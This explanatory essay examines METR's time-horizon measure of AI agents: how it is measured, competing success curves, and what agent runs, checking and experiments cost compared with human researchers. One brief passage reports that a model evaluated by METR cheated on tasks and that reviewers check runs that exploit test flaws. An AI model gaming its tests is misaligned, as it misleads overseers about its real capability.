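# From AI Time Horizons to the Expected Cost of a Completed Research Task

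## What a time horizon measures, and the costs it leaves out

The time horizon of an AI agent is the length of task it completes with a stated probability, where length is the time a skilled human needs. An agent with a 50% horizon of 8 hours succeeds on about half of the tasks that take a skilled person a working day. (An agent is a language model inside a program that lets it run code, read the results and keep going until it submits an answer.) METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a non-profit, introduced the measure in 2025. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, calls METR's plot of horizons "the most famous chart in AI".

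If an agent finishes half of all 8-hour research tasks, a first estimate of its value as labor is four hours of work per attempt, or $600 for a researcher who costs $150 an hour. This estimate leaves out most of the costs, including running the agent and checking its results. Half the attempts also leave the task unfinished, and an undetected error may do more damage than the task was worth. To price all this, we first need to know what the "8 hours" and the "half" refer to.

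### How METR measures a horizon

METR starts from a set of tasks that a program can score. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) uses 170. Sixty-six are single steps of software work that take a person between one and thirty seconds, such as picking out the file most likely to hold a password. Another 97 come from HCAST and cover software, machine learning, cybersecurity and reasoning, with lengths from a minute to around 30 hours. The last seven are open-ended machine learning engineering problems from RE-Bench, at eight hours each. For example, fixing a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation counts as a 9-minute task, and writing custom graphics-processor code to speed up a tool for testing trades counts as an 8-hour task.

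Next, people do the tasks. METR's own staff timed the very short ones, and outside professionals with about five years of relevant experience on average did the rest. These professionals worked in the same environment as the agents and earned bonuses for finishing and for finishing fast. Kwa and colleagues drew on more than 800 such attempts, totaling 2,529 hours. The task length, *t*, is usually the geometric mean of the times of the people who succeeded. However, METR sets every RE-Bench task at 8 hours by convention, and the researchers estimated the time for 21 of the HCAST tasks because they had no usable human attempt.

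Because *t* is an average over successful attempts, multiplying it by a wage leaves out what an employer pays for failed ones. On HCAST, METR kept 286 successful attempts out of roughly 460, discarding the failures and some attempts with other faults, such as the use of forbidden AI tools. A comparison that includes the cost of the agent's failures but not the researcher's is therefore somewhat unfair to the agent.

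A larger distortion runs in the opposite direction, because the people METR timed were new to each task. METR's measurements page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, advises readers to think of a 2-hour task as one that takes a new hire or a freelancer two hours. Kwa and colleagues checked how much this matters on a small set of problems from METR's own code, and found that contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained it. A task that takes a contractor 8 hours would then take a maintainer between 27 and 96 minutes, so at $150 an hour the human alternative would cost $67 to $240 instead of $1,200. The agents' success on these problems was consistent with the contractors' times but lower than the maintainers' times would predict. Anyone applying the method to a real team therefore needs an outsider's time on each task to estimate the agent's chance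 of success, and the time of whoever would otherwise do the work to price the human alternative. The invented example below assumes that the two times are equal.

The agents then attempt the tasks. Kwa and colleagues gave each agent about eight runs per task, and METR now launches six. Each run counts as a success or a failure. Where a task has a graded score, METR picks a threshold that represents human performance, and an agent that comes close to it but falls short scores zero. Reviewers also check runs that may have exploited a flaw in the test, and their rulings can change the result a good deal. In its June evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) found that the horizon depended heavily on how it treated the model's cheating.

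The last step is a curve. METR fits a logistic regression, the standard model for a yes-or-no outcome, to each agent's results, with the logarithm of task length as the only predictor. Written with logarithms to base 2, the success curve is

p(t) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β · log₂(h/t)))

where *p(t)* is the probability that one attempt at a task of length *t* succeeds, *h* is the 50% horizon, and *β* is the slope. The term log₂(h/t) counts how many doublings separate the task from the horizon. When *t* equals *h* it is zero, and the formula gives one half. Each further doubling of task length multiplies the odds of success by exp(−β). With β = 0.6 that factor is 0.55, so an agent with even odds at 8 hours has odds of 0.55 to 1 at 16 hours, a 35% chance, and odds of 1.82 to 1 at 4 hours, a 65% chance.

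The 80% horizon follows from the same two parameters. A success probability of 0.8 means odds of 4 to 1, so the exponent has to satisfy

β · log₂(h/t) = ln 4 ≈ 1.386

With β = 0.6, this gives log₂(h/t) ≈ 2.31, so h/t ≈ 5. The 80% horizon is therefore about a fifth of the 50% horizon. If an agent's 50% horizon *h* is 8 hours, its 80% horizon is roughly 1 hour 37 minutes. A slope of 0.6 is close to what METR saw, since Kwa and colleagues report 80% horizons roughly five times shorter than 50% horizons. The ratio varies between models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released by Anthropic in early 2025, had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of about 15 minutes, a ratio of about four, which implies a slope near 0.7.

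*p(t)* is an average over tasks of length *t*, so the agent's chance of success on a particular task can be higher or lower. A 50% chance at 8 hours could mean that the agent has an even chance on every 8-hour task, or that it always solves half of them and never the other half. METR found a mix of the two. On tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, a range that includes the horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5, an agent running that model succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A user who has already watched the agent fail once at a particular task should therefore expect less than *p(t)* from the next try. The curve's logistic shape is also an assumption. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that difficulty for AI systems barely rises between 2 and 30 minutes of human time.

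### The values, and the tasks behind them

In May 2026 METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its measurements, with a 50% horizon of "at least 16 hours" and an 80% horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes. The first is a little over five times the second, which corresponds to a slope of 0.59, or less if the true 50% horizon is above 16 hours. With the same update METR added a notice to its chart: "Measurements above 16 hrs are unreliable with our current task suite."

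Horizon estimates for the most capable models are imprecise because METR has too few long tasks. To locate the point where an agent succeeds half the time, METR needs tasks on both sides of it, including plenty that the agent fails. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) states that the tasks behind the original horizon calculation mostly took contractors 8 hours or less. METR enlarged the suite in January 2026, and when METR (2026) re-estimated 14 models on the new version, the results generally fell within the earlier confidence intervals. That is reassuring for those models but does little for models at the upper edge of the suite's range. When Claude Opus 4.6 came out in February 2026, METR put its 50% horizon at about 12 hours, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours. David Rein, a researcher at METR, called the measurement "extremely noisy". Lee attributes the uncertainty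 to the model solving some of the hardest tasks in the suite, which left METR with little to bound the estimate from above.

An interval that wide greatly affects a cost calculation. With the slope held at 0.6, a horizon of 5 hours gives a 40% chance of success on an 8-hour task, and a horizon of 66 hours gives 86%. Both horizons are compatible with the same published measurement. A buyer who uses only the central value of 12 hours gets 59%, which doesn't show this range.

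METR has since changed the tasks it uses to measure capabilities. Its September 2026 evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5 (METR, 2026) used five tasks for capability testing, including a constrained version of a contest to train a small language model quickly. On 20 November 2026, METR published an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), whose full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report in MIT Technology Review, the update adds more open-ended tasks and tasks that METR estimates would take people far longer than those in the original suite. The May values come from the older suite, so the November update is the better starting point for a current frontier horizon.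 Horizons are growing fast enough that any single value is out of date within months. Kwa and colleagues found a doubling time of 212 days over 2019 to 2025, and Newsroom America gives four months.

The new tasks also bear on whether a time horizon measured in software carries over to research. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. Kwa and colleagues had already found a milder drop in performance when they scored their longer tasks on 16 features of messy real work, such as novelty or a finite resource. Each additional feature was associated with a success rate about 8 percentage points lower than task length alone would predict. Their tasks averaged 3.2 of the 16 features, and they estimated that writing a good research paper would have between 9 and 15. None of their tasks scored above 8, so the fitted line can't be extrapolated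 that far, but its direction indicates that a success curve from METR's suite is probably too optimistic for research. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) supports this with internal measurements. It estimates that in October the company's agents completed 35% of research tasks of four to eight hours on their own.

### The missing costs

A time horizon, however accurately measured, does not include the cost of running the agent. METR runs each agent at a fixed budget, and Kwa and colleagues set the limit on tokens (the units of text by which providers meter and bill a model's use) high enough for success to level off. This is a sensible way to find out what a model can do, but it means that *p(t)* is the chance of success after paying for a generous run, and two agents with the same horizon may differ widely in what a run costs.

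In a note on alternative measures of agent capability, METR argues that spending should include every cost, experiments as well as the model's own computation. In research, the experiments can cost more than that computation, because a task such as speeding up a model's training requires training the model, perhaps many times. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric to calculate exactly when AI agents become more expensive* describes a study of this kind, in which METR let each agent spend up to $10,000 per run on computing and operating costs. The study converted agent runs, experiments and human labor into dollars, which the time horizon doesn't do.

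Checking is also free, or nearly free, in METR's suite because every task comes with a scoring program. Most research tasks have no such program. If an agent reports that a new training method works, a person has to read the code, look at the data and perhaps repeat the experiment before anyone can rely on the claim. That work may take much of the time the agent was supposed to save. Someone also has to check the first attempt to know whether a second is needed.

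The suite also attaches no penalty to being wrong. *Against the METR graph*, Witkin's hostile critique of the measure, quotes METR's own list of the ways its tasks differ from real ones. Two entries concern cost directly: few tasks require using a limited resource sparingly, and very few penalize mistakes. Any estimate of whether AI will replace knowledge workers needs a success rate, so Witkin goes too far in concluding that the benchmark reveals almost nothing about the question. But he is right that a failed run in METR's suite has no consequences beyond the run itself, whereas in a research program colleagues can spend weeks building on a false result.

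### An invented example

The following example adds these costs back, using round numbers for an agent with a 50% horizon of 8 hours. That horizon is below the frontier of May 2026 and at the upper edge of the range that METR's original tasks covered well. The researcher's rate is $150 an hour, which METR assumed in the study that The Decoder describes. The prices of a run and of a check are invented, and both grow in proportion to task length.

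| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| t | Task length: the time a skilled human needs | Varies |
| h | 50% horizon | 8 hours |
| β | Slope of the success curve, per doubling of task length | 0.6 |
| p(t) | Success curve: the probability that one attempt succeeds | 50% at 8 hours, 80% at 1.6 hours |
| c | Attempt cost: the money spent on one agent run, experiments included | $20 per hour of t |
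| v | Checking cost: the cost of deciding whether one attempt succeeded | $30 per hour of t |
| w | Hourly cost of a researcher; wt is the human cost of the task | $150 |
| f | False acceptance rate: the share of failed attempts that the check wrongly passes | Varies |
| D | Extra damage of one wrong result that passes | Varies |
| L | Failure loss: the average damage per failed attempt, f × D | Varies |

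The failure loss *L* covers only damage beyond the cost of the wasted run, the check and redoing the task. If the check misses one failed attempt in ten, and each miss does $2,000 of damage, *L* is $200. *L* has no fixed value in the example because it depends on what people do with the result. A wrong number that costs little in an exploratory plot could cost a great deal in the data for a large training run.

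For an 8-hour task, running the agent costs $160 and checking its work costs $240, while a human researcher would cost $1,200. The $400 total is a third of the researcher's price, but it buys a correct result only half the time. After a failure, the user can pay for another attempt, or give the task to a person once a set number of attempts have failed, a policy known as human fallback. The cost per completed task is the expected total spending until there is a correct result. Dividing it by task length gives the effective labor rate, the price of an hour of human-equivalent work when an agent does it. If an 8-hour task ended up costing $1,000, the rate would be $125 an hour, $25 less than the researcher's. A researcher-equivalent is the amount of AI work that replaces one researcher's output on a stated mix of tasks. The definition has to include the mix because success varies with task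 length, and the agent in the example succeeds on 86% of one-hour tasks but only 23% of 32-hour tasks.

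## How success falls off above and below the measured horizon

A published horizon gives one point on an agent's success curve. To price tasks of other lengths, we also need the curve's shape, and shapes that fit METR's results about equally well can give very different success rates. In the invented example, an agent with a 50% horizon of 8 hours would succeed on 23% of 32-hour tasks under METR's logistic curve, but on only 6% under a simpler curve proposed by Toby Ord, a researcher at the University of Oxford.

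### Three curves through one point

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, took his proposal from survival analysis, the branch of statistics that studies how long things last before they fail. Its basic quantity is the hazard rate, the chance of failing in the next short stretch of time given no failure so far. Ord suggested that an agent's hazard rate is constant, with time counted in hours of human work rather than hours of computing. The agent then resembles a radioactive atom, and its 50% horizon is its half-life:

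p(t) = 2^(−t/h)

Doubling the task length squares the success rate, so an agent with a 50% chance of completing one day's work has a 25% chance of completing two days' work. We would see this if a task were a chain of subtasks, each with an independent chance of failure, and the agent could not recover from failing one.

The Weibull curve adds a second parameter, *k*, which lets the hazard rate change as the task goes on:

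p(t) = exp(−ln 2 · (t/h)^k)

Setting *k* to 1 gives Ord's curve. The hazard rises over the course of a task when *k* is above 1, as it does for a machine that wears out, and falls when *k* is below 1. With a falling hazard, the longer an agent has worked without failing, the less likely it is to fail at the next moment. That could happen if most failures come from misunderstanding the task at the start, or if the agent finds and repairs its own mistakes.

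METR's curve, which statisticians call log-logistic, can be written in the same style:

p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^(β/ln 2))

With β = 0.6 the exponent is 0.87. Curves of this kind come from educational testing, where the odds of a right answer depend on the gap between a student's ability and a question's difficulty. The formula assumes nothing about how a run unfolds, but it implies a hazard rate. With β = 0.6 that rate falls throughout, from about 12% per hour after one hour of the task to 5.4% at 8 hours and 2.1% at 32. The Weibull with k = 0.6 gives 12%, 5.2% and 3.0% at the same points. A constant hazard would be 8.7% per hour throughout.

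Below the horizon the three curves stay fairly close. On one-hour tasks, the agent in the example succeeds 92% of the time with a constant hazard, 82% with the Weibull and 86% with the log-logistic. Above the horizon they separate quickly. The table gives 1/p, the average number of attempts per success when the agent tries each of many tasks once. (Retrying a single task is a different matter, because one failure makes another more likely.)

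| Task length | In the example | Constant hazard | Weibull, k = 0.6 | Log-logistic, β = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 × horizon | 16 hours | 4 | 2.9 | 2.8 |
| 4 × horizon | 32 hours | 16 | 4.9 | 4.3 |
| 8 × horizon | 64 hours | 256 | 11 | 7 |

Under a constant hazard, tasks far beyond the horizon are practically unaffordable. Under the Weibull and log-logistic curves, the cost rises more gradually. These two curves are hard to tell apart up to four times the horizon, but they eventually diverge because only the log-logistic has a power-law tail. Far above the horizon, each doubling of task length multiplies the log-logistic's 1/p by a fixed factor, here about 1.8. For the Weibull, each doubling multiplies the *logarithm* of 1/p by 2^k, so the factor on 1/p itself keeps growing. Its tail is therefore not a power law, contrary to an informal suggestion Ord once made. At 32 times the horizon,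 the Weibull needs 256 attempts per success and the log-logistic 21.

For the agent in the example, the last two rows are entirely extrapolated because METR has no tasks longer than 30 hours. The data between 8 and 30 hours are also limited. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports that only 5 of the suite's 31 tasks of 8 hours or more have measured human times; the other 26 have estimates.

### Hamilton's reanalysis and Ord's revision

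Ord had compared his curve with METR's only by eye, and he called for a formal test. Hamilton (2026) ran one in a January blog post, fitting Weibull and logistic curves to METR's results. Every model had a *k* below 1, with the leading models between about 0.6 and 0.9, and the humans METR had timed had a *k* of about 0.37. Newer models had lower hazard rates overall, but *k* showed no clear relation to capability. Hamilton reran the analysis on new METR data in early February and found much the same.

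If the human value is right, people's success rates fall more slowly than agents' on long tasks. Suppose a person and an agent both have a 50% horizon of 8 hours, but *k* is 0.37 for the person and 0.6 for the agent. On 64-hour tasks, the person succeeds 22% of the time and the agent 9%. On one-hour tasks, the agent succeeds 82% of the time and the person 73%. A low *k* is therefore an advantage only above the horizon. However, the human value is less certain than it looks, because METR's human data pool many people of different ability. Ord pointed out in 2025 that a mixture of people who each have a constant hazard gives a combined success curve that falls more slowly than an exponential.

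Ord withdrew his constant-hazard hypothesis on 4 February 2026 in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*. He changed his mind because *k* was significantly below 1 for every model, mostly around 0.6. The better fit alone did not persuade him, since a curve with an extra parameter always fits at least as well.

Hamilton's analysis gives much less reason to prefer the Weibull to METR's logistic curve. The Weibull fitted better for seven models and the logistic for seven others, and an overall comparison slightly favored the logistic. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) tested how well various curves predicted results left out of the fit. The Weibull again did about as well as the standard logistic, and a logistic with one slope shared by all models did best.

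Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in late 2025, had an outstanding 50% horizon but only an average 80% horizon. A low, human-like *k* would produce that pattern, so Ord expected Hamilton's fit to give the model a low *k*. The fitted value was instead close to those of other agents, which left Ord "pretty puzzled". His best guess was that the data for any single model are noisy.

### Testing the curves on published horizons

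Published pairs of 50% and 80% horizons can test the constant-hazard curve. The 50% horizon sets its only parameter, so under a constant hazard the 80% horizon must be ln(0.8)/ln(0.5) = 0.32 times as long. The other two curves each have a second parameter that can be chosen to match any pair exactly, and the table gives that value.

| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | 80% horizon under a constant hazard | Matching k | Matching β |
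|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 59 min | 15 min | 19 min | 0.83 | 0.70 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, original suite | 4 h 49 min | 27 min | 1 h 33 min | 0.48 | 0.41 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | At least 16 h | 3 h 6 min | At least 5 h 9 min | 0.69 or less | 0.59 or less |

When Ord wrote his first essay, the best model was Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and its measured 80% horizon of 15 minutes was well within the noise of the 19 minutes predicted by a constant hazard. For Claude Opus 4.5, the constant-hazard prediction is more than three times the measured value. Uncertainty about the 50% horizon doesn't explain the gap. METR's *Time horizon limitations* (2026) leaves open whether the true 50% horizon is 3.5 or 6.5 hours, but even 3.5 hours would imply an 80% horizon of 68 minutes, which is still too long.

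However, these pairs are weaker evidence than two separate measurements would be. Both horizons come from one fitted curve, so the gap between them only reflects the curve's slope, which is sensitive to a few failures on easy tasks. The logistic curve gives a strong agent almost no chance of failing a one-minute task. If the agent does fail one, the fitted curve becomes flatter, which raises the 50% horizon and lowers the 80% horizon. METR demonstrated the size of this effect by changing Claude Opus 4.6's results so that it passed every task under 15 minutes. Although its record was now strictly better, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while its 80% horizon almost doubled to over two hours.

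An error also caused part of the gap for Claude Opus 4.5. Until March 2026, METR's fitting procedure penalized steep slopes, which raised the 50% horizons of strong models and lowered 80% horizons generally. Removing the penalty cut recent 50% horizons by up to 20%. A later refit suggests that the gap was unusually sensitive to how the horizons were estimated. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao 2026) used the same release of METR's data but kept only tasks that an agent had attempted at least twice. It found a 50% horizon of 132 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 and an 80% horizon about a quarter as long, at roughly 33 minutes. The 50% horizon had more than halved, while the 80% horizon had hardly changed. The penalty's effect is too small to explain this, so most of the change must come from other differences, such as the choice of tasks. An inflated 50% horizon may therefore explain most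 of Ord's puzzle, without anything odd in how the model fails.

A cost estimate should use a slope fitted across many models rather than one model's pair of horizons. METR's finding that a shared slope predicts best also supports this. For the example's β of 0.6, a cautious range would be 0.4 to 0.7, the values in the table. Across that range, the success rate at 32 hours varies only from 20% to 31%, which is small compared with the drop to 6% under a constant hazard.

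### Why the 99% horizon is so uncertain

Some work is useful only if it is nearly always right, and it is natural to ask how long a task an agent can do with 99% reliability. In the example, the three curves give these answers:

| Required success rate | Constant hazard | Weibull, k = 0.6 | Log-logistic, β = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 2 h 35 min | 1 h 13 min | 1 h 37 min |
| 90% | 73 min | 21 min | 38 min |
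| 99% | 7 min | 25 seconds | 2 min 23 s |

The highest estimate of the 80% horizon is about twice the lowest, but for the 99% horizon it is 17 times the lowest. The curves get their shape from the middle of the data, where agents succeed on some tasks and fail on others. The 99% horizon lies far outside that region, so a small change in slope moves it a long way. In the log-logistic, 99% success means odds of 99 to 1, so the 99% horizon is the 50% horizon divided by 99^(ln 2/β). Raising β from 0.6 to 0.7 increases it from 2 minutes 23 seconds to 5 minutes.

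Ord reports that for real models the Weibull puts the 99% horizon at a twentieth of the log-logistic value. Hamilton found that the gap keeps widening as the required success rate rises, reaching a factor of a hundred. Only part of the gap comes from the shape of the tails. With *k* set to 0.71, the Weibull in the example matches the log-logistic at both the 50% and the 80% horizon, and their 99% horizons differ only by a factor of two. A twentyfold gap therefore means that the two fitted curves already differ in steepness at lower success rates. Ord slightly favours the Weibull a priori but concludes that 99% horizons are "deeply uncertain", which this calculation supports.

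There may not be a 99% horizon. People sometimes fail even trivial tasks, and METR cites research that puts the rate between 1 in 200 and 1 in 100. If an agent fails 1 in 200 tasks however short they are, the log-logistic 99% horizon in the example drops from 2 minutes 23 seconds to about one minute. If it fails 1 in 100, no task is short enough for it to reach 99% success. More tasks would settle the question in principle, but Hamilton estimates that telling the curves apart at very low failure rates would take more than 10,000 to 20,000 tasks, ideally independent ones, and METR's suite has 228.

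This uncertainty also affects forecasts. A fuller version of *Is There a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* points out that if the hazard rate halves at every stage of a task, all horizons double together, whatever the shape of the curve. The delay between one agent reaching 50% success on tasks of a given length and a later agent reaching 99% is then the number of doublings between the 50% and 99% horizons, multiplied by the doubling time. Ord originally estimated this delay at about four years, using a doubling time of seven months. With the more recent doubling time of four months, it is about two years under a constant hazard rate, two and a half under the log-logistic, and nearly three and a half under the Weibull. All these estimates assume that the slope stays the same.

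### Length as a stand-in for difficulty

If a 32-hour task were four independent 8-hour tasks in a row, the agent in the example would complete all four 6% of the time, as a constant hazard rate predicts. METR's curve instead gives 23%. Either agents become more reliable as they work, which is how Hamilton and Ord interpret a *k* below 1, or the parts of a long task differ from 8-hour tasks picked at random.

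The second explanation is that tasks differ in difficulty. A single curve fitted to all of them can show a falling hazard even if the agent's hazard is constant within each task. Suppose half of all tasks are easy, with a half-life of 32 hours, and half are hard, with a half-life of 2 hours. The agent then succeeds on 58% of 4-hour tasks. A single constant hazard would imply 12% success at 16 hours, but the mix gives 36%, because nearly all the successes at that length come from the easy tasks.

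Ord mentioned this possibility in a footnote to his first essay. Zhao has since proved that any Weibull curve with *k* of 1 or less can arise from a mix of tasks that each have a constant hazard, and so can any log-logistic curve whose 80% horizon is at most a quarter of its 50% horizon. Hazards that rise within each task can produce the same curves if the tasks vary enough in difficulty. Hamilton's result that *k* is below 1 therefore describes the suite as a whole. It can't show that agents become less likely to fail as a run goes on, however many tasks METR adds.

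Repeated runs of the same task can help show whether the hazard changes during a task. Under a constant hazard, succeeding twice at an 8-hour task means surviving 16 hours of risk at that task's difficulty. Averaged over tasks, the chance of two successes at 8 hours should equal the chance of one success at 16 hours. Two successes should be rarer than that if the hazard falls during a task, and more common if it rises. In METR's original data, they were more common. For GPT-5, the chance of two successes on a 2-hour task matched the chance of one success on a task of about two and a half hours, instead of four. The five strongest models in that release all showed this pattern, with intervals that excluded a constant or falling hazard. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian also found that repeated runs tended to agree, with 83% of the sets of runs being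 all successes or all failures, against about 60% if the runs had been independent.

Zhao's result is evidence against a falling hazard within tasks, but it is far from showing a rising one. The calculation assumes that the spread of difficulty is the same at every task length. The finding also disappears in METR's newer data when Zhao uses only tasks with measured human times, where none of the ten strongest models shows a clear effect. Even if the finding holds, it could mean that difficulty for an agent grows faster than human time, rather than that the hazard rises within a task. Distinguishing these explanations would require running agents on the same task at several lengths.

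For an employer who hands over many tasks and accepts or rejects each result, the average depends only on the success rate at each length, not on what produces it. The cause does matter for how to organize a long task. Passing each part of a 32-hour task to a fresh agent would lose reliability if agents really become more reliable as they work, but not if the falling hazard comes from a mix of easy and hard tasks.

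Tasks of equal length vary greatly in difficulty. Moss (2026), in *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, estimated this variation with a model that gives every task its own difficulty. A task one standard deviation harder than average for its length was as hard for AI as an average task 4.7 times as long, so an 8-hour task of that sort would be as hard as a typical 38-hour one. Because of this variation, "80% success" can mean either the success rate on a task of average difficulty for its length or the average success rate over all tasks of that length. In Moss's model, Claude Opus 4.5 had an 80% horizon of about 110 minutes in the first sense and only 5 minutes in the second.

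A buyer who doesn't know in advance which tasks are hard needs the second. METR staff replied to Moss that their curve is close to it because they fit it to all runs at each length. Their value for the same model was 42 minutes. A statistician who works with METR built a model similar to Moss's and got 80% horizons about twice METR's for recent models. He suspected that Moss's horizons were so low because many task lengths in the data are estimates, and errors in those estimates look like differences in difficulty. METR's value lies between the two, so it is a reasonable default for the cost calculation, but the 80% horizon is still uncertain by a factor of at least two.

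## The cost of one attempt, and of retrying until one succeeds

The success curve gives the chance that one attempt works. To get a price from it, we also need to know what an attempt costs and how many attempts a correct result takes. In the invented example, an attempt at an 8-hour task costs $160 and succeeds half the time, so a correct result should cost $320 on average, about a quarter of the researcher's $1,200. This calculation is weaker than it looks, because estimates of what real agents cost disagree widely and because dividing by 50% assumes that the agent is as likely to succeed at a task it has just failed as at a new one.

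### What a run costs

Ord's *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* (December 2025) proposes calculating an agent's hourly cost by dividing the cost of one attempt at a task as long as its 50% horizon by the task's length. That length is the time a human would take, so an agent that spends $60 on a 2-hour task costs $30 an hour even if it finishes in ten minutes. Ord asked METR for its spending records but learned that they were unsuitable for this calculation, because METR gives agents such large budgets that the total spent can be many times what an agent needed.

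Ord examined a chart from METR's evaluation of GPT-5 that plots each agent's 50% horizon against the money spent, with logarithmic scales on both axes. The human line is nearly straight, because an 8-hour task costs about eight times as much as a 1-hour task. The agents' curves rise and then flatten.

On such a chart, every line of constant hourly cost has a slope of 1. An agent's hourly cost is therefore lowest where its curve just touches one of these lines, which Ord called the sweet spot. Doubling the spending more than doubles the horizon below this point and less than doubles it above. Ord also marked a saturation point, where the slope has fallen to 0.1, so 10% more spending lengthens the horizon by only 1%. He admitted that the choice of 0.1 is somewhat arbitrary. METR's published horizons are closer to measuring the saturation point than the sweet spot.

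| Agent | Lower hourly cost | Higher hourly cost |
|---|---|---|
| o3 (OpenAI) | $40 at its sweet spot | $350 at its full horizon of 1.5 hours |
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | $13 on 45-minute tasks | $120 on 2-hour tasks |
| Grok 4 (xAI) | $0.40 at its sweet spot | $13 where its plateau begins |

The human engineers on the chart cost $120 an hour. By Ord's reading, GPT-5 costs about $10 for a 45-minute task and $240 for a 2-hour task, so a task 2.7 times as long costs about 25 times as much. An o3 attempt at a 1.5-hour task would cost $525 and fail half the time, while an engineer would charge $180. Ord also found that agents with longer horizons tended to have higher hourly costs. He called this "moderate evidence" that hourly costs are rising exponentially, and that the growth in METR's horizons comes partly from spending that can't keep growing at the same rate.

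He warned against relying too heavily on the comparison with human wages. Judging from METR's page, the prices for OpenAI's reasoning models were still estimates taken from the older model o1, and the true costs could be several times lower. Some curves also jump at the end because the agent submitted its answer only at the last moment, which hides its earlier progress. The chart also covers only a handful of models.

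A more basic problem is that the horizontal axis shows the spending limit per task, and most runs cost much less than that. Raising the limit from $10 to $240 lets the agent finish some expensive tasks of 4 to 16 hours, which raises its fitted horizon to 2 hours or more. Dividing the limit by that horizon then assigns the cost of much longer tasks to a 2-hour task. In a later reanalysis of METR's run data, GPT-5's successful runs on tasks of one to two hours had a median cost of only $1.29. Across models, successful runs near the 50% horizon cost about 3% of the human price, with no upward trend. Horizons grew almost as fast when only successes that cost less than 1/32 of the human price were counted.

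Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* explains why agents can remain competitive even as their total cost rises. If a new model does longer tasks at the same low fraction of human cost, it costs more to run, but hiring a human for those tasks would cost more too. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* also observes that harder tasks often need more steps. Ord's conclusion would be supported only if agents' costs rose relative to human costs, and the run data don't show that.

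The reanalysis is therefore a better guide than Ord's figures to the price of a typical run. However, 3% is probably too low for *c*, because it leaves out failed runs, which a buyer also pays for. Some of OpenAI's reasoning models were expensive to run on tasks they failed. At $150 an hour, 3% comes to $4.50 per hour of task length. The example's $20 leaves room for expensive failures and a modest amount of computing on experiments.

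### How fast the price is falling

The cost of a given level of AI performance is falling steeply. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach et al., 2025) found that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls by a factor of 5 to 10 each year. *The Plunging Price of Thought*, by Luke Emberson and David Roodman of the research group Epoch AI, estimated a 13-fold annual fall since 2023, which is 47% a quarter according to Hindustan Times' *AI gets cheaper, but human thought remains priceless*. For each score, Emberson and Roodman took the cheapest model that could reach it and counted the tokens it used as well as the price per token. In one of their examples, reported in Pplware's *Nem a eletricidade, nem as baterias*, a score of 81% on GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice test of doctoral-level science, cost $0.30 per question with o3 and $0.0004 with GPT-5.6 Luna less than 18 months later.

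These declines are for short questions with known answers, and only a buyer who keeps switching to the cheapest model would benefit fully. They also slow with time. Emberson and Roodman found that the cost of achieving a given score falls 66% a quarter when a model first reaches it, but only 32% a quarter two years later. Over a year, the cost would fall 75-fold at the first rate but less than 5-fold at the second.

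Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, could not establish that the price of a completed task has fallen. The quality-adjusted price per token fell about 40% a year between January 2025 and July 2026, with a 95% interval from 10% to 59%. To get a price per task, Zhu multiplied each model's token price by the number of output tokens it used on a fixed set of tests. Three versions of this index, each covering different months, gave annual changes of +36%, +120% and −38%, and every interval included zero. Zhu has withdrawn a per-task result reported in an earlier version of the paper.

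The main weakness of Zhu's index is its token counts, which Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks AI models, measured in July or August 2026 and Zhu applied to every earlier month. The index therefore can't show whether a model's token use changed over its life. Zhu's result doesn't contradict Emberson and Roodman's, because the per-task data include only 14 of the 87 models on their cost frontier. Zhu's result is also closer to a trend in *c* than to a trend in the cost of a correct result, since it counts a model's tokens whether or not its answers are right.

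The steep declines apply best to work that agents can already do. A laboratory that keeps giving agents the same kind of 1-hour task can expect *c* to fall several-fold each year. A laboratory that moves to longer tasks with each new model may see no fall in the hourly price, because reaching the highest scores still takes expensive models and long runs. In a passage that METR quotes, Gundlach and colleagues write that frontier performance "continues to demand higher frontier expenditure" even while any fixed capability gets cheaper.

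### Adding the cost of experiments

The cost *c* also includes computing for the experiments, and this part has little to do with task length. A researcher might take eight hours to set up either a regression that costs a few cents to run or a training run that costs thousands of dollars. The researcher would have to pay for the experiment too, so its cost belongs on both sides of the comparison. But an agent that retries may pay for the same experiment several times.

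Suppose that the $160 in the example covered only the model's computation, and that the 8-hour task also needed experiments costing *e* dollars. With an even chance of success on each attempt, the agent's expected cost is (160 + *e*)/0.5. The researcher's is 1,200 + *e*, assuming the researcher succeeds on the first attempt. The two are equal when *e* is $880. If the experiments cost $200, the agent's total is $720 and the researcher's is $1,400. If they cost $2,000, the agent's total is $4,320 and the researcher's is $3,200.

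Cheaper models hardly change this. If the model's computation were free, the break-even point would rise only from $880 to $1,200. A buyer can save more by having the agent try its idea on a small version of the experiment first, so that most failures happen before the expensive run. The calculation may also overstate the agent's cost, because it assumes that every failed attempt uses the full experiment budget, and an agent that never gets its code to work may not spend any of it.

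### Dividing by the chance of success

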